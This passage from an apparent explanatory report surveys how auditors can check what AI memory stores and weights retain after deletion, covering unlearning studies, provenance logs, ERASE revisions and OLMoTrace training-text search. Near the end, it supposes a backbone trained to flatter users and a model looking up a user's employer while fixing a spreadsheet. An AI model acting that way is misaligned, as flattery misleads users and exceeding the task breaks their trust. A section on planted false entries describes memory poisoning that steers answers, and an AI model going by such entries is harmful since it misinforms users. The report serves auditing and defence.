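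Zhang and colleagues then measured recovery in two ways. They asked the assistant, which had to find the evidence with its own search, and they gave the same model all the surviving evidence directly. The table shows the results for a store of unaltered messages, with the range across four models:

| What the system deleted | Recovered by asking the assistant | Recovered from the surviving evidence |
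|---|---|---|
| The messages that state the secret | 57–60% | 96–99% |
| Also the ten messages its search ranked highest | 19–23% | 59–62% |
| Instead of those ten, ten that a language model chose from the top twenty | 8–11% | 41–46% |

After the last method, more than four in ten secrets were still recoverable, but an auditor who only asked the assistant would think that about nine in ten had been removed. Deleting the direct statements and at most five other well-chosen messages would have been enough to remove any secret, but the search often failed to find those messages. It did worst with chains like the one about the contract, because their messages don't resemble the deletion request.

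These percentages don't estimate how often real secrets survive. Zhang and colleagues deliberately built about 16 sufficient sets for each secret and gave the model exactly the right messages. But someone who already suspects the answer may know where to look for them.

### Inference from the weights

If the remaining facts are in the weights, nobody can list them to check what they imply. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained four models on facts about invented families. One fact to remove was that Camila Flores has a child, Wyatt Ross. That fact also follows from two others, that Xavier Ross is her husband and that he is Wyatt's father. To block such deductions, a method must also remove some of the supporting facts. None of four unlearning methods could, on average, delete 80% of the facts it needed to remove and still keep 80%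 of the rest.

The rule behind this example fails for stepchildren, but a good guess at a private fact may be harmful enough. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes a model that apparently no longer stores which county Bridgewater Township, New Jersey, is in. The model still stores the fact that a neighbouring town is in Somerset County, which makes Somerset the obvious guess.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, repeated this kind of test on larger models, using 100 facts from the Harry Potter books that are each supported by many other facts. They scored how far unlearning broke the known routes to each fact, with 1 meaning that it broke all of them. With one common unlearning method on Gemma 4 31B, removing only the fact itself scored 0.39. Also removing all the supporting facts they had found scored 1.00, but the model then gave its old answers to only 20%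 of questions about neighbouring facts. Removing a smaller selection of supporting facts scored 0.58 and preserved 84% of those answers. This compromise worked better on Qwen3.5-27B, where the same method scored 0.88 and preserved 89%.

A text store makes part of this task easier, because an auditor of a limited memory model could apply family rules like these directly to the "entity, relation, value" entries that remain. The check would cover only the rules the auditor thought of, and the many names for the same relation would make those rules harder to apply.

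Withholding a fact from training may not keep it out of the weights either. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), models fine-tuned on data that only implied a piece of information could state it without writing out any reasoning. In some cases, they could do this even when they couldn't infer the information from the same kind of examples in a prompt. A limited memory model might similarly work out a fact even if the annotators had withheld every direct statement of it.

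### Deleting vectors with a known source

For a vector store, the obvious remedy is to record where each entry came from. Ramesh (2026) tested this with Google's Gemma 3 in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* His system stores the vectors that the model computes while it reads a conversation and logs which exchange produced them. In one example, a user mentions three bikes, later reports buying a fourth, and then asks the assistant to forget the update. The system excludes the vectors from that exchange and recalculates how much each remaining vector contributes.

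Ramesh first checked this calculation against an independent one on the same remaining vectors, and the two agreed almost exactly. He then compared the edited memory with one built by rerunning the model on the conversation without the exchange. These differed because the model had computed the edited memory's later vectors after reading about the fourth bike. In the wider tests, an attacker could still detect that the memory had once held some of the records.

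The main tests used only eight short records and one size of model, but the cause is general, because a log shows which vectors an exchange produced directly and not which others it influenced. For a memory layer that learned its slots in pretraining, the equivalent comparison would be with a model retrained without the text, and retraining for each request would be far too expensive.

### When one change makes other entries false

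An auditor also needs to know whether the store is up to date. If a king succeeds a queen, a new article about the succession doesn't correct the older entries that name the queen as head of state of Scotland. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, address this with ERASE, a method that revises the store whenever a document arrives:

1. Retrieve the stored facts most similar to the document.
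2. Have a language model decide whether the document supports each fact, leaves it unchanged or makes it false.
3. Have the model rewrite the false ones into true statements where possible. If the store says "Mary and Bob work at UPS" and the document says that UPS fired Mary, the new entry is "Bob works at UPS".
4. Extract new facts from the document and add them.

Li and colleagues tested ERASE on news articles and on simulated conversations between people whose lives change. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on the conversations. In the first three columns, the speakers stated every change. In the last column, the model had to infer some changes, for example that two people stop being colleagues when one changes jobs.

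| Store | No change | One change | Two or more changes | Two or more, some only implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages of text | 84.4% | 57.8% | 55.2% | 26.8% |
| Separate facts, never revised | 82.6% | 62.6% | 62.0% | 32.1% |
| Separate facts, revised by ERASE | 82.0% | 65.3% | 65.2% | 31.7% |

Revising entries helped when the speakers stated the changes, although with Llama more of the gain came from splitting the text into separate facts. With Mixtral 8x7B, most of the gain came from the revisions when there were two or more changes. On the news articles, ERASE ended up 13 points ahead of a store of passages with Mixtral and about 6 points ahead with Llama. When changes were only implied, ERASE gave no clear benefit over unrevised facts, partly because the search didn't find all the entries that needed revision. Both models are old and small by current standards, and stronger ones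 might do better.

ERASE makes one part of an audit easier because each entry has a dated history of when it was true. But a rewritten entry starts a new history, and its wording comes from a language model rather than a document. Li and colleagues warn that mistakes in these rewrites could accumulate. An operator who wants an auditable store should therefore keep the old wording and a link to the document that prompted the change.

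### False and planted entries

Anyone who can add text to a store, or to a website that it copies, may be able to change the model's answers. Jeripity Venkata tested five models with a false sentence already in the prompt, and four of them gave the false answer at least 94% of the time. The test therefore doesn't show how often a search would return a planted entry.

Provenance records, which list where each entry came from and when, are a partial defence. If a website proves unreliable, the operator can find all the entries from it and delete them together. Eywa also checks that exact details in an extracted fact, such as names and dates, match its source. But Joshi notes that a source can be wrong, and provenance shows only that the source supports the entry.

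Automatic revision makes the damage from a false article harder to undo. If a false article about Mary leads ERASE to rewrite five older entries, deleting the article doesn't restore them, so the record has to include revisions too. In a vector store, a false statement in the training text leaves no entry that a person could recognise as false.

### Tracing an ordinary model's output to its training text

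The main alternative, searching the model's training text, requires no new architecture. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the training text of the Allen Institute's OLMo models for exact matches with a response. For the largest of these models, that text contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The system finds the longest matching stretches, keeps those made up of the rarest combinations of tokens, and shows up to ten documents for each.

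The search is fast because the index sorts every position in the training text by the words that start there. If the whole text were "to be or not to be", the sorted list would be:

1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
5. to be
6. to be or not to be

The phrase "to be happy" would go between the fifth and sixth lines. The line with the longest match must be next to that place, so one search shows that "to be" occurs in the text and "to be happy" does not. Finding the place takes only about 40 steps, even with trillions of tokens, because each step halves the remaining list. The system splits the index into 12 parts and searches them in parallel. Tracing a response of 458 tokens took 4.46 seconds on average.

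In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the system found documents with the same words, so the model could have learned the fact from them. But it may have learned the fact from other documents that word it differently, and deleting the matching ones might have changed nothing. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the output or as a citation for it.

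An auditor can test an entry in a text store by removing it and running the prompt again, but testing a training document this way requires retraining the model. Research such as *TRAK* (2023) tries to estimate which training examples cause a model to state a fact, but Liu and colleagues consider influence functions, a classical method of this kind, too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens.

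A missing match isn't conclusive either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts an exact match, so on fragments longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse than another method at ranking the true source first.

OLMoTrace can therefore show whether the training text contains a statement, but not whether the model learned it. It also can't help with removal, because deleting a document from the index doesn't change the model. But it covers everything the model trained on, provided the developer makes that text available, so it could be useful alongside a store. An auditor of a limited memory model could search the training text for statements of a deleted fact that the annotators missed, since the model is most likely to have stored those in its weights.

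### Goals, dispositions and skills

If a developer trained two backbones to use the same store, one to give frank advice and the other to flatter users, an audit of the store would give identical results for both. How a model treats people, what it tries to achieve, and how well it can plan or calculate all depend on the backbone and need no entry in the store.

A model may also learn a disposition that its training text never states. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites work by Betley and colleagues in which models learned a behaviour from examples and could then describe it when asked. A search of the examples for that description could find nothing, even though the model had learned the behaviour from them.

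*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to examine moral judgements by the largest OLMo model. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The decision's small share is not surprising, because a decision is probably much shorter than the reasoning before it. But finding a word such as "acceptable" in the training text would not explain why the model chose it.

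A log of lookups gives some evidence about a model's behaviour. If a model looks up its user's employer while supposed to be fixing a spreadsheet, an auditor has good reason to investigate. The auditor can't tell from the log whether the model misunderstood the task or had some other aim, and would have to vary the task and examine the backbone to find out.
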